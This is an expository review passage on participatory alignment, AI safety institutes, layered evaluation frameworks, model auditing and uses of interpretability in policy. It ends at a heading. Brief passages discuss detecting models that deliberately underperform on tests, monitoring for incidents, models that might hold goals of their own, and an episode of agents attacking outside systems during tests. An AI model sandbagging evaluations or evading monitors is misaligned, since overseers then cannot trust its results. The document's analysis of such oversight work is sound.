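At Stanford, Hadfield-Menell applied the same mathematics to a case where the features matter to different people. If the designers ignore the feature that matters to you, the machine takes resources from what you care about, and you end up worse off than if nobody had built it.

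In a small example, three people value x, y and z respectively, and each person's utility is the square root of their amount. The amounts must add up to 9, and each person starts with 3. A machine then maximises √x + √y and ignores z.

| | Before (3, 3, 3) | After (4.5, 4.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First two people together | 3.46 | 4.24 |
| Third person | 1.73 | 0 |
| Total | 5.20 | 4.24 |

The machine has succeeded in making the two people it serves better off. The third loses everything because the total amount is fixed. Total utility falls because each person's utility is the square root of their amount, so an extra unit is worth less to someone who already has plenty. If utility equalled the amount, the total would stay at 9, although the third person would still lose 3. The unlimited loss in the second theorem can't occur here because z can't fall below zero.

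Total utility may rise at first. If the machine starts from (1, 1, 7) and raises x and y together, total utility climbs from 4.65 to 5.20 before it falls to 4.24. Overall value also rises and then drops in an example from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which a system that recommends online content pursues advertising revenue and engagement quality but ignores diversity and community well-being. A developer who stopped measuring early would report an improvement, even though the excluded person in the three-person case would have been losing from the first step.

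As people in the Stanford audience pointed out, the argument depends on the features being independent. Suppose the third person also gains half a unit of benefit from each unit of x or y, so their utility is √(z + (x + y)/2). The machine makes the same move, but the third person's utility now falls from 2.45 to 2.12, and the total rises from 5.91 to 6.36. If the third person wants the same thing as the first, so that their utility is √x, it rises from 1.73 to 2.12 even though nobody consulted them. In hiring, a clearer application form may help people its designers never thought about, but a fixed number of interview places can't be shared that way. Interests can also conflict directly, which makes exclusion worse.

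Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to stop the machine from changing the features its goal omits. With z fixed at 3, a machine starting from (1, 5, 3) could still move to (3, 3, 3), which raises the first two people's combined utility from 3.24 to 3.46 without changing the third's. But somebody has to know that z exists, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that protecting a large, unknown set of features is difficult. The other remedy is for a person to revise the machine's goal at regular intervals.

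Neither remedy requires the third person to have a say. A developer who knew about z and cared about it could protect it alone. Hadfield-Menell's argument for participation therefore also needs the premise that outsiders are more likely to know what has been left out, or more willing to insist on it. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The argument also supports including people's concerns in a system's goal more directly than it supports Valenzuela and Harding's conclusion that the safety community should be widened.

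### Two attempts to ask the public

Developers usually decide what a language model should value. *Desired behaviors*, a study of how machine learning researchers came to talk about ethics, traces one influential set of criteria, that models be "helpful, honest, and harmless", to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell of Anthropic and others. They chose these criteria partly because they were "simple and memorable". OpenAI and DeepMind later adopted the criteria with small changes.

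In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States, which Valenzuela and Harding list as women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latinos. The groups discussed sample language model outputs that the researchers had chosen. The researchers then turned the discussions into rules for experts in fields such as human rights to review. These rules differed in important ways from those that developers had written, and participants reported that the process made them feel empowered. This suggests that it matters who is consulted, but it doesn't establish that a model trained on the new rules would treat those groups better.

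In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) went as far as training a model. Anthropic worked on the project with an outside organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges possible answers against a written list of principles, the "constitution", and those judgements guide the training of the final model. Anthropic's own staff had written the usual constitution.

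The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They couldn't do the same for race, because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. To choose among the statements, Huang and colleagues sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and gave each statement a score:

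score = (share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree)

Because the score multiplies each group's share of agreement, a large group can't easily outvote a smaller one. If 98% of one group and 70% of the other agree, the score is 0.69, below the final constitution's cut-off of about 0.72. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless calls the process a kind of majority rule. The rule protects a minority only if the sorting identifies it as a group. Suppose a statement offends one person in twenty, everyone else agrees with it, and the objectors are all in a group that makes up half the sample. The statement then passes easily, with a score of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The rule can also block an unpopular principle, but it can't secure one that matters greatly to only a few people.

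The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the comparison model on all nine social dimensions tested, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to put the matter in a positive light where the other model would refuse. Valenzuela and Harding describe the differences in bias as relatively small. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model obeyed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely such models follow individual principles.

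The objection to STELA at Stanford was that a leading AI developer ran the study and its researchers wrote the rules. *CALMA* (2025) adds that the researchers also selected the dialogues and fixed the themes in advance. Much the same is true of Collective Constitutional AI. The researchers wrote 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. They removed or reworded others, leaving 275, and set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. Huang and colleagues are open about these choices, give sensible reasons for them, and argue that the starting statements probably made little difference.

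A fairer procedure would not fully answer the objection. Participants could influence what the model learned, but they had no power to make Anthropic use the model or to challenge how it behaved afterwards. By Bovens' definition, this was consultation rather than accountability. One suggestion at Stanford was to look for equivalents of the ways citizens contest a political constitution, such as going to court or disobeying it. Some participants also thought this stage of development was too late to change a model's values.

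### Governments choose their words

Governments can decide which risks receive public money. In November 2023 the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, defined AI safety broadly. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, quotes her call to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to humanity, individuals and vulnerable communities. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, she also asked whether explicit deepfakes are not also an existential threat to a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with them.

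In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* describes a move towards work on cyberattacks, fraud and chemical weapons, and away from a broader interest in misinformation and effects on society. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work "won't change" but also spoke of a "renewed focus" on people who would use AI against the country. The US government also dropped "safety" that year, renaming its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US institute had previously described its purpose as understanding and mitigating the risks of advanced AI.

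A new name is weak evidence that an institute's work has changed. Britain's institute works closely with those of Canada and Australia, which have kept "Safety" in their names. The duties and money that a government assigns are better evidence. In October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government justified its plans by citing the need to withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, the institute will also help develop ways to contain AI agents that go wrong, and ministers want to change a cybersecurity bill to cover "loss-of-control" risks. "Security" therefore includes much of what worries researchers who focus on catastrophes, though the announced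 plans offer much less to a rejected job applicant.

The institute doesn't fully control what it tests, either. It gets models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* cites earlier reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In September the institute said that nobody outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By 12 October it was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though the government has not named all of them.

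### When there is no time to ask everyone

Critics of wider participation can point out that recognising some dangers takes expertise. Few people could say which laboratory steps make a pathogen more dangerous, or which flaw would let an AI agent escape a test. Huang and colleagues faced a mild form of this problem. They excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, because an earlier trial that included them had produced poor data. They also removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing its constitution couldn't make it do so.

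Consultation also takes time. Even in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, revising the machine's goal works only if the machine doesn't change the world faster than people can react. Delay can also hurt the people participation is meant to help, and the Stanford workshop discussed how to stop long conversations from delaying justice.

One response is to divide the work between the public and experts. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) asked representative samples of Americans what a chatbot should try to achieve or avoid in conversations about mental health, including suicide, and combined their answers with expert knowledge. This makes sense when the two groups are answering different questions, but setting a threshold for intervening involves both questions at once. Suppose a more sensitive setting would identify ten more people in danger but also send emergency services to two hundred who don't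 need them. Experts can estimate both numbers, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how many unnecessary visits are worth one life saved.

The case for letting experts decide is strongest when almost everyone agrees that an outcome would be terrible and people disagree only about how to prevent it. Even then, urgency justifies a quick decision that others can challenge later, and it doesn't follow that the experts should all work for the developer. Hugging Face, for example, had no say when OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July 2026.

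## How do layered evaluation frameworks work, and where do they put model internals?

The most common test of a language model is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, argues that developers need such tests. But, following the field of system safety, it also argues that testing a model alone cannot establish that it is safe. The paper proposes a three-layer framework that also considers the context in which a model is used.

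### Three layers of context

The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts. An evaluator might measure how often a model states falsehoods, how much worse it performs in some languages than in others, or how much energy it uses per answer. The name "capability" is slightly misleading, since the layer includes a model's faults as well as its skills.

Evaluations at the human interaction layer test whether a system works for the people who use it or see its output, whether it works equally well for different groups, and whether people come to rely on it too much. These evaluations need human participants. Weidinger and colleagues considered simulated participants too new a method to base decisions on.

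The systemic impact layer covers an AI system's effects on whatever it becomes part of, such as one hospital, a labour market or the natural environment. Some of these effects are too small to detect in a single conversation and show up only across a population.

With the CV screener, a capability evaluator would compare the scores of matched applications. Someone studying human interaction would check whether recruiters ever overrule the score. An evaluator at the systemic layer might check whether the same people are losing out at every employer that bought the tool.

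Each layer adds context to the one before, but Weidinger and colleagues say the layers are not ordered in time or importance. Before a system is finished, researchers can check its training data, run experiments on why people believe false claims, and study how a comparable technology affected the economy. Outer layers can also influence inner ones, because the opinions of the people who label training data shape the model. One method can also serve two layers. Testers who attack a model to make it misbehave learn both what it can produce and how much effort a malicious user would need.

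Forecasts of systemic effects can come early, but Weidinger and colleagues also write that researchers can measure harm to society only after deployment. Any decision to release a system therefore has to rest partly on guesses about the outer layer, because the evidence that might prove a forecast wrong comes only after release.

Layered frameworks assign a different party to lead the evaluation at each layer. Model developers know the most about their models and have the main responsibility for evaluating capability. Companies that build applications can see how customers behave, so they lead on human interaction. Governments, civic groups and other outsiders are often best placed to study systemic impact. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) stress in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that this division is a matter of degree. No layer belongs entirely to one party, and a single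 company may build both the model and the product.

### Following misinformation outwards

In May 2023, an AI-generated image on Twitter led several news outlets to falsely report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly fell. Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as their main worked example. It can't be measured directly, so they break it into narrower concepts and look for a measure of each.

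At the capability layer, evaluators can measure factuality by checking a model's statements against Wikipedia or a database of facts, or by asking whether a reliable source supports them. But factuality doesn't determine whether an output misleads people. A fake video of a cat scuba diving may fool nobody, and a real photograph may mislead people if someone attaches it to a false story. So evaluators also need to measure credibility, for example by how closely a generated image resembles real ones. They might also ask experts how much an output would matter if it appeared just before an election.

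Credibility also depends on the audience, so the next step is to study people. Researchers can test whether participants recognise synthetic content, whether it deceives them, and whether it changes their political opinions. They should also test remedies, because labelling some items as fake can make people more inclined to believe unlabelled ones.

At the systemic layer, researchers can track public trust in the media or measure how much false synthetic content circulates. Weidinger and colleagues also discuss a related worry, that AI will degrade shared sources of knowledge. They cite a study that compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, between places with different levels of access to an AI system.

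Simplified arithmetic shows why the outer layers can change a verdict. Suppose an assistant gives n answers, a fraction f of them are false, and users believe a fraction b of the false ones. The number of false answers that users believe is then

M = n × f × b

Assistant A gives a million answers, of which 3% are false, and users believe a fifth of those, so M is 6,000. Assistant B also gives a million answers, and only 2% are false, but it is more persuasive and users believe two-fifths of its errors, so M is 8,000. B scores better on the benchmark but misleads people more often. If B's users are journalists whose fact-checkers catch three-quarters of those errors before anyone acts on them, and nobody checks A's answers, B's figure drops to 2,000 and A is the more misleading of the two. The formula also gives zero for the true but misleading posts about vaccines that Narayanan and Kapoor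 discussed.

### Choosing what to measure

Weidinger and colleagues argue that evaluation is never value-neutral, because somebody has to choose which harm to test for, how to measure it and what score counts as a pass. Their best evidence comes from two benchmarks, Winogender and Winobias, which began as tests of whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers now use them as general tests of bias because they measure whether a model links certain jobs with men or women. Researchers who evaluate image models then adopted the same definition of bias. A model could get a perfect score on such tests and still treat older or disabled people badly.

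A test can also measure the wrong thing. Researchers found that one test of stereotypes counted harmless associations, such as "Norwegian" with "salmon". Even with a good measure, evaluators must decide what score is acceptable for each use. An error rate that is tolerable in a tool for writing fiction may be unacceptable in one that delivers news.

Weidinger and colleagues want pass marks to come from legitimate institutions or processes, such as expert groups, democratic bodies, or deliberation that includes the people affected. As a first step, they ask evaluators to write down the choices they made, which would help outsiders who want to object. They also warn that evaluation can itself do harm, for instance when it requires sorting people by ethnicity or sexual orientation, and some groups would rather not be measured.

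### What the surveys counted

Weidinger and colleagues collected every evaluation they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023, provided somebody had applied it to a generative AI system and published the results. They sorted the evaluations by type of harm, kind of output and layer.

They found three gaps. Several harms, including threats to human autonomy and damage to the environment, had few or no evaluations. About 75% of the evaluations examined text, only four covered audio, and none covered video. Most also ignored context. Weidinger and Isaac report that 85.6% assessed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

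The peer-reviewed version, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), is based on a search of academic databases, policy organisations' websites, developers' technical documents and citation lists. The group also invited submissions from other researchers.

| | Weidinger and colleagues | Rauh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How they found evaluations | Known to the authors and reviewers | Systematic search and public call |
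| Cut-off date | 10 October 2023 | 15 December 2023 |
| Evaluations of representation harms | 83 | 95 |
| Share of those about gender and occupation | 17% | 23% |
| Audio evaluations | 4 | 4 |
| Video evaluations | None | None |

The larger collection, of more than 200 evaluations, showed the same three gaps. This is reassuring about the first search, but it isn't independent confirmation, because mostly the same people did the sorting. Rauh and colleagues also searched only for English-language publications and didn't check the quality of what they found.

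Newer figures are hard to find. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2024 study for the claim that under 6% of evaluations considered human interaction and under 10% considered broader context. In the 2023 split, human interaction had the larger share. The larger search may have changed the proportions, or someone may have swapped the two numbers. The text of the 2024 study gives no percentages by layer, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, more than 84% of the evaluations were at the capability layer, and both counts stop in 2023, before AI agents came into wide use.

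The percentages count published evaluations, so they are a poor guide to effort or risk. A benchmark that a developer runs thousands of times counts once, as does a year of fieldwork in a hospital. Companies also test products on users but often don't publish the results. In October 2023, ChatGPT had been public for less than a year, and effects on a labour market take longer than that to measure. The shortage of human interaction studies is harder to excuse, because researchers could have begun those in a laboratory.

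### Where the internals go

Weidinger and colleagues place model internals in the capability layer, mostly in a footnote. The footnote lists the technical parts an evaluator might examine: training data, components such as the model's architecture, "the model itself, such as pre-training embeddings", and outputs. An embedding is a vector that a model uses to represent a word or an image.

Their main text also mentions tools for assessing what associations a trained system has learned, and cites two papers on embeddings. These use a simple kind of internals evidence. For a word w, and two sets of words A and B, the researcher computes

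s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

where a runs over the words in A, b runs over those in B, and cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If A contains male words and B female ones, a negative score for "nurse" means that its vector lies closer to the female words. The researcher reads this from the vectors and never asks the model to write anything.

For the capability layer, the appendix on methods describes human annotation, benchmarking and adversarial testing. It includes no methods for studying model internals, such as classifiers trained on activations, sparse autoencoders, steering or ablation. The "open-ended probing" it recommends means trying out prompts to see how the model responds, which is unrelated to the probes that internals researchers train.

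The surveys found the same imbalance in practice, with evaluators mostly examining outputs and paying less attention to training data or filters. Rauh and colleagues suggest that access is part of the reason, since companies keep their data and filters private but let anyone query their models. Access can't fully explain the lack of attention to internals, though, because their search covered Llama and Falcon, model families whose weights outsiders could download. They also observe that AI practitioners favour automated benchmarks because these are familiar. Familiarity probably matters as much as access, and in 2023 running a benchmark was also far easier than interpreting activations.

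It makes sense to put internals in the capability layer, because the framework sorts evaluations by what they examine, and weights and activations are parts of the AI system. But it doesn't sort them by kind of evidence, so a study showing that a representation causes a model's errors would belong to the same layer as a benchmark that counts the errors. Someone using the framework to plan an evaluation would find no advice on when the first is worth the extra effort.

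### From a direction to a lost job

Weidinger and colleagues say that results at one layer can foreshadow results at another, which suggests a way to connect internal findings to the outer layers. Their treatment of energy shows how this might work. A developer measures the electricity a model uses per answer. That figure alone is a poor guide to environmental damage, which depends on the local power grid and on where a data centre gets its cooling water. Once a study of those conditions shows how much damage a given amount of electricity does, the developer's figure becomes a useful early warning.

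An internal measurement could be used in the same way, but researchers would have to establish each step. Suppose they find a direction in the CV screener that represents gaps in employment, and steering along it lowers an applicant's score by five points. As in the framing trap, the effect on the applicant depends on the recruiter. If she interviews everyone above 60, an applicant who falls from 85 to 80 still gets an interview, but one who falls from 62 to 57 does not. Whether losing the interview harms that applicant's career depends on what other employers do.

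The first step can fail too. When Weidinger and colleagues advise evaluators to compare different measures of the same harm, they cite a 2021 paper by Goldfarb-Tarrant and others, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. The intrinsic metrics are association scores of the kind described above. They were an unreliable guide to bias in the tasks for which people used the vectors. This result concerns older and simpler representations, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence at each step.

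Evidence from model internals could show a systemic evaluator something that output tests might miss. If ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. If all ten use one model and it scores each person the same way every time, the chance is 50%. Real employers write different job descriptions, so the real chance should lie between those figures. An internals researcher might show that the same representation lowers an applicant's score whatever the job description, which would suggest that applicants can't avoid the problem by applying elsewhere. Showing that this had happened would still require hiring records. The framework doesn't rule out combining internals evidence with systemic evaluation, but Weidinger and colleagues don't propose it.

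### A common language for two communities

Weidinger and colleagues claim that the framework can coordinate work between ethics and safety researchers. In their account, the two groups separated partly because one studied present harms and the other future ones. Generative AI brings them closer because the same models raise both concerns at about the same time.

The framework does have room for both. It applies all three layers to dangerous information, as it does to misinformation. An evaluator could test whether a model gives out harmful biological knowledge, then study whether people using it in a laboratory might follow dangerous instructions by accident, then model how a new pathogen could spread. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) also offers some support. It describes evaluations by features such as the setting, the source of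 the inputs and the method of scoring, and applies one list of features to a fairness evaluation and to three evaluations of biological threats.

This coordination is modest, because two research groups can file their work under the same headings without reading each other's results. Stronger coordination would require one group to change what it does because of what the other found. Weidinger and colleagues say that combining results from all the layers gives a comprehensive evaluation, but they give no procedure for combining them and don't say who should do it. The claim is even weaker for internals research, which is connected to the other layers only by the general remark that one layer may foreshadow another.

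A critic could also object that layers make it easier for each group to keep to its own layer. A laboratory leads on capability and outsiders lead on societal effects, and neither has to wait for the other because evaluations at each layer can proceed in parallel. A team studying internals can then leave the recruiter to others, and a team studying job markets can do the same with activations.

Part of this objection is unfair. Specialists exist for good reasons, and Weidinger and colleagues explicitly share responsibility across the layers. The surveys also show that researchers were already concentrating on the capability layer before the framework existed, so the framework can't have caused this. But the objection does identify a weakness, because a division of labour depends on each specialist knowing what to hand over. A developer may report an average error rate over a benchmark, while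 the company building a medical product needs the rate for the questions its patients ask. If nobody is responsible for getting from the first rate to the second, both can do their jobs properly and the company will still have a number it can't use.

### Auditing the company as well

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes another three-layer scheme, this one with more attention to what passes between levels. Each layer is a kind of audit. A governance audit examines the company that makes a model, including its development process, its incentives and who is responsible for what. A model audit examines the language model after its initial training and before release. An application audit examines a product built with the model.

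Each audit should inform the others. For instance, auditors who monitor a product after launch depend on the developer having a plan for it, and only a governance audit can check that the plan exists. The auditors monitoring the product should then report their findings to the developer.

Weidinger and colleagues begin with the AI system and work outward, leaving the organisation's own governance to broader audits. Mökander and colleagues begin with the people and products that auditors can inspect, and their scheme has no separate audit for effects on a whole society. The difference would have mattered in the Hugging Face breach. A capability evaluation could have measured how readily agents attacked outside systems, but examining why staff restarted the tests on 7 July required an inquiry into the company.

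Mökander and colleagues argue that auditors should look beyond applications, because some risks arise upstream, such as those from the choice of training data, and developers are responsible for foreseeable risks at the stages they control. They also insist on independent auditors, because a company's own auditors may collude with it or its managers may ignore them. But they leave aside who should appoint the auditors and how to ensure that anyone acts on the findings. In Bovens' terms, they describe how a forum could learn what an actor has done, but not how it could impose consequences.

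In the auditing literature, a model audit examines a system's decision-making logic. When software follows explicit rules, auditors can do this by reading the source code. With a language model, they instead examine how the developer designed it, what data it learned from and how it scores on benchmarks. These were reasonable substitutes when nobody could read the model's logic directly, and internals research is an attempt to get closer to examining the logic itself.

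A model audit could include evidence from model internals if auditors have enough access, although the usual list of things to examine leaves it out. Mökander and colleagues distinguish three broad levels of access. At the lowest, auditors see only public information about how the developer built the system. At the middle level, they can manipulate the model's parameters, a form of white-box access that is enough for steering and ablation. At the highest, they have everything the developer has, including training data and internal processes.

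### Treating the system as a black box

More recent work has moved towards outputs and their consequences. In the 2025 paper, Weidinger and colleagues, who now include researchers from Berkeley, Microsoft and Anthropic, argue that the field needs a mature science of evaluation. They draw on older industries to recommend measuring what happens in real use, continuing to improve the measures, and funding lasting institutions.

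Their examples show that measures change as people learn. Carmakers and regulators first blamed accidents on drivers, then began to consider how well cars protect their passengers in a crash, and later added pedestrians and cyclists. After COVID-19 vaccination began, an American database of suspected side effects helped reveal cases of heart inflammation, and health authorities changed the dosage recommended for the young men most at risk. Similar feedback could improve AI benchmarks. If monitoring shows that programmers misunderstand a model's correct code, developers can add a test of whether the code is easy to read.

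Institutions that evaluate models need money. HELM, a Stanford project that compares language models on a shared set of tests, spent $38,000 and used 20,000 hours of processor time on a single run with 30 models in 2022, even though two companies let it use their models for free. The older benchmarks ran on a laptop in a few hours.

For generative AI, Weidinger and colleagues recommend a behavioural approach that treats systems as black boxes, because people use these systems for an open-ended range of tasks, the same input can produce different outputs, and relationships with users develop over time. They also think that studying behaviour can help translate between studies of society and computational methods. This is sensible, since a sociologist and an engineer can both understand "the assistant gave wrong advice in one conversation out of fifty", while few sociologists could use a list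 of sparse autoencoder features.

Weidinger and colleagues' case for the black-box view is weaker as a reason to leave internals out. They mention that nobody can easily trace an output back to designers' choices, but studying behaviour avoids that difficulty without solving it. They also say that a science needs testable theories, and a claim about which representation produces an error is one. Drug regulators monitor patients, but they also want to know how a drug works, because the mechanism can suggest which patients to watch. Weidinger and colleagues say only that the black-box view can be helpful, so they could accept this argument. Still, an evaluator who followed their advice would have no particular reason to look inside the model.

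Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere have worked on the more basic problem of defining exactly what an evaluation measures. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement task like the one social scientists face when they measure concepts such as democracy. Defining the concept in a separate step lets people who can't write a benchmark argue about what it should measure. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, found this step demanding enough that they built AI tools to produce a structured definition. They also supply a worksheet for checking the definition's quality.

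Chouldechova, Atalla and Barocas (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, start from a method in political science in which a researcher turns a broad concept into a precise one, designs a procedure for recognising it, and applies the procedure to cases. They add that evaluators must do the same for the context and the metric.

Nothing in this standard restricts it to outputs, and it would suit internals research rather well. For example, a researcher studying the "expertise" direction in a hiring model would first have to define expertise, including whether it covers skills learned outside formal employment. The procedure might be a projection onto that direction, and the researcher would need to check that the projection doesn't instead track the prestige of an applicant's university. The context would include the job, the pool of applicants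 and the employer's instructions to the model. Applicants could dispute the definition without knowing any linear algebra, and a recruiter could see whether the finding applied to her own vacancy.

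## What have researchers on model internals proposed?

Safety researchers asked social scientists for help years before Weidinger and colleagues proposed their three layers. Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that developers have to study people if they want to train AI to do what people want. Training often relies on human judgement, which is biased in ways that only experiments can measure. In debate, one proposed training method, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right. AI systems in 2019 were too limited for a realistic trial, so Irving and Askell suggested that people play the debaters.

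This gave social scientists a useful but narrow job. They might find out whether judges tend to side with the more confident speaker, and engineers could then adjust the training. The participants supply data about human judgement, but they don't choose what the finished system is for. The experiments don't involve model internals, since a judge sees only what the debaters say.

### An agenda for developers and users

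Later proposals do deal with internals. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (2024), Curtis, Iyer and colleagues set out fifteen proposals for bringing social context into safety research. In the proposal on interpretability, they want better explanations for both developers and users. Of the fifteen proposals, seven concern governance, five understanding AI systems, and three effects on society. They include work on liability law, support for whistleblowers and the investigation of accidents. Kirk-Giannini, who also co-wrote "What Is AI Safety?", is one of the agenda's fourteen authors, and most of the discussion behind it took place at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley.

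Developers need to know which concepts and algorithms a model relies on. A model might use a protected characteristic such as gender, which the developer could try to remove from its representations. It might contain false, private or dangerous information, which the developer could edit out or treat as a reason not to release the model. It might also represent goals of its own, which could be dangerous in a very capable model. Developers would study these problems with the probes and interventions that internals researchers already use.

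To help users decide when to rely on a model, Curtis and colleagues suggest that models quote their sources, state their uncertainty, or decline questions they would probably get wrong. Developers could also build a model so that its decisions pass through named concepts that a user can correct. For example, a recruiter might find that a CV screener has recorded two years of management experience, correct it to six, and see how the score changes. Much of this, such as checking a quotation against its source, does not require studying the model's internals.

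The proposal differs most from ordinary internals research in how it would judge success. An internals researcher usually tests an explanation by changing some activations and observing the output. Curtis and colleagues also want to test whether the explanation helps people do anything better. One of their measures is simulatability, or how well a person can predict the model's behavior, for example after a change to the input. Suppose recruiters predict whether changing one line of a CV will raise its score. If they are right 60% of the time without an explanation and 75% with it, the explanation has added 15 percentage points. If their accuracy drops to 50%, the explanation has misled them, even if it describes the activations accurately.

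Other tests would measure whether a person and a model working together do better than either alone, or whether an explanation helps people anticipate deception. Curtis and colleagues want researchers to run these tests in settings close to the intended use, because people's culture, knowledge and goals affect what they take from an explanation. This standard is demanding and expensive to meet, but it would catch a failure that tests on the model alone would miss.

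### Five uses in law and policy

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account from within the field of how interpretability methods could serve law and policy. Its contributors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, several universities and other organizations. They observe that efforts to govern advanced AI rarely specify how understanding a model's mechanisms would help, and they suggest several uses. They say less about what each use would require of a method, but much of this can be inferred from the use itself.

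The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. Methods for studying model internals could help evaluators bring out dangerous abilities, plan better attacks on the model, and check that it isn't deliberately doing badly on a test. That last task would require distinguishing an ability the model is hiding from one it lacks.

Ruling out a problem in a model is harder than finding one, because evaluators have to know how often their method misses. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden ability, and the method never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance that a model has the ability from 10% to about 5% if the method detects half of the models that have it, and to about 0.6% if it detects 95% of them. Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers will need much better methods before they can show that nothing in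 a model would make it deliberately misbehave, but they think narrower claims may be feasible sooner. For example, if researchers could identify every component of a network, even basic descriptions of those components might show that none relates to bioweapons.

The second use is detecting and investigating incidents. The AI Act also requires developers of these models to report serious incidents, and Sharkey and colleagues think internals methods could be used to monitor a model continuously for events that need reporting. That requires a very low rate of false alarms. If ten conversations in a million are real incidents, a monitor that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 10,000 false alarms and ten correct alerts. Cheap follow-up checks could narrow these down, but they would need funding.

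After an incident, investigators could look for the features of the input that led to it, then use them to find similar failures and build better monitors. They would need a record of the input, the exact version of the model, and a method for separating causes from coincidences. In the Hugging Face breach, the outside investigators worked only from text. With suitable access, an internals researcher might have tested whether the agents that never described the attack as out of scope still represented it that way internally.

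A third use, which Sharkey and colleagues call more speculative, is checking whether companies comply with regulation or states with treaties. The inspected party may have a reason to cheat, so the method would have to work even on a model trained to defeat it, and the inspector would need proof that the inspected model was the one in use. Neither requirement arises when a laboratory studies its own model for its own research.

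Fourth, internals methods could be used to explain a model's decisions. EU data protection law gives people a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" by a system that relies solely on automated processing. A rejected applicant would need an explanation of her own case that is faithful to what the model computed and clear enough to challenge. But Sharkey and colleagues themselves say that mechanistic interpretability developed to explain how a model solves a general class of problems, whereas earlier methods aimed to explain why it made a particular decision. A finding that the CV screener penalises career gaps on average doesn't establish that a gap cost this applicant her interview. If a recruiter made the final decision, the employer might also argue that the right doesn't apply.

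The fifth use concerns copyright. Under US law, an object from which a work can be reproduced with the aid of a machine counts as a copy, so a model that can output a novel word for word may itself be a copy of it. Sharkey and colleagues suggest using internals methods to find and remove memorised works. A method would have to distinguish texts that the model can reproduce from those it can only discuss, and remove the first kind without damaging the second. It would also have to stop untested prompts from recovering a removed work, since a work that any prompt can recover is still in the model.

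### The field's warnings about itself

Sharkey and colleagues admit that interpretability research had so far produced few tools that anyone used to make leading systems safer. They attribute this partly to disagreement about the field's purpose. Some researchers want understanding for its own sake, while others want a tool that performs a task. They also cite the philosopher Maya Krishnan's objection that researchers who start from interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem itself. If the aim is to stop a hiring tool from discriminating, the answer may be different training data or no tool at all. Her objection is close to what Selbst and colleagues call the solutionism trap.

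Critics say that interpretability researchers have often failed to compare their tools with baselines, which are simpler methods run on the same task, when those baselines don't involve interpretability. They also say that researchers have judged their own tools by a more lenient standard. Sharkey and colleagues concede that their methods did not outperform black-box ones at the time. They add that a method that comes close can still be worth developing, because it may improve later or complement the stronger method. This is a reasonable argument for funding research, but it gives a regulator no reason to require the method yet.

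They are also concerned that much of the progress in interpretability has come from company teams, because companies publish selectively and often have a financial interest in the results. If a company tries a method on twenty behaviours, succeeds on four and publishes only those four, readers can't tell that the success rate was 20%.

Sharkey and colleagues also report that the research has been misused in lobbying. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords inquiry that critics often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Sharkey and colleagues call the claim false. Internals research is unusually easy to misuse in this way because few legislators can check it and a picture of labelled features makes a model seem understood. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still write that nobody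 understands how these networks work or can reliably control what they do.

### How far the methods can carry these uses

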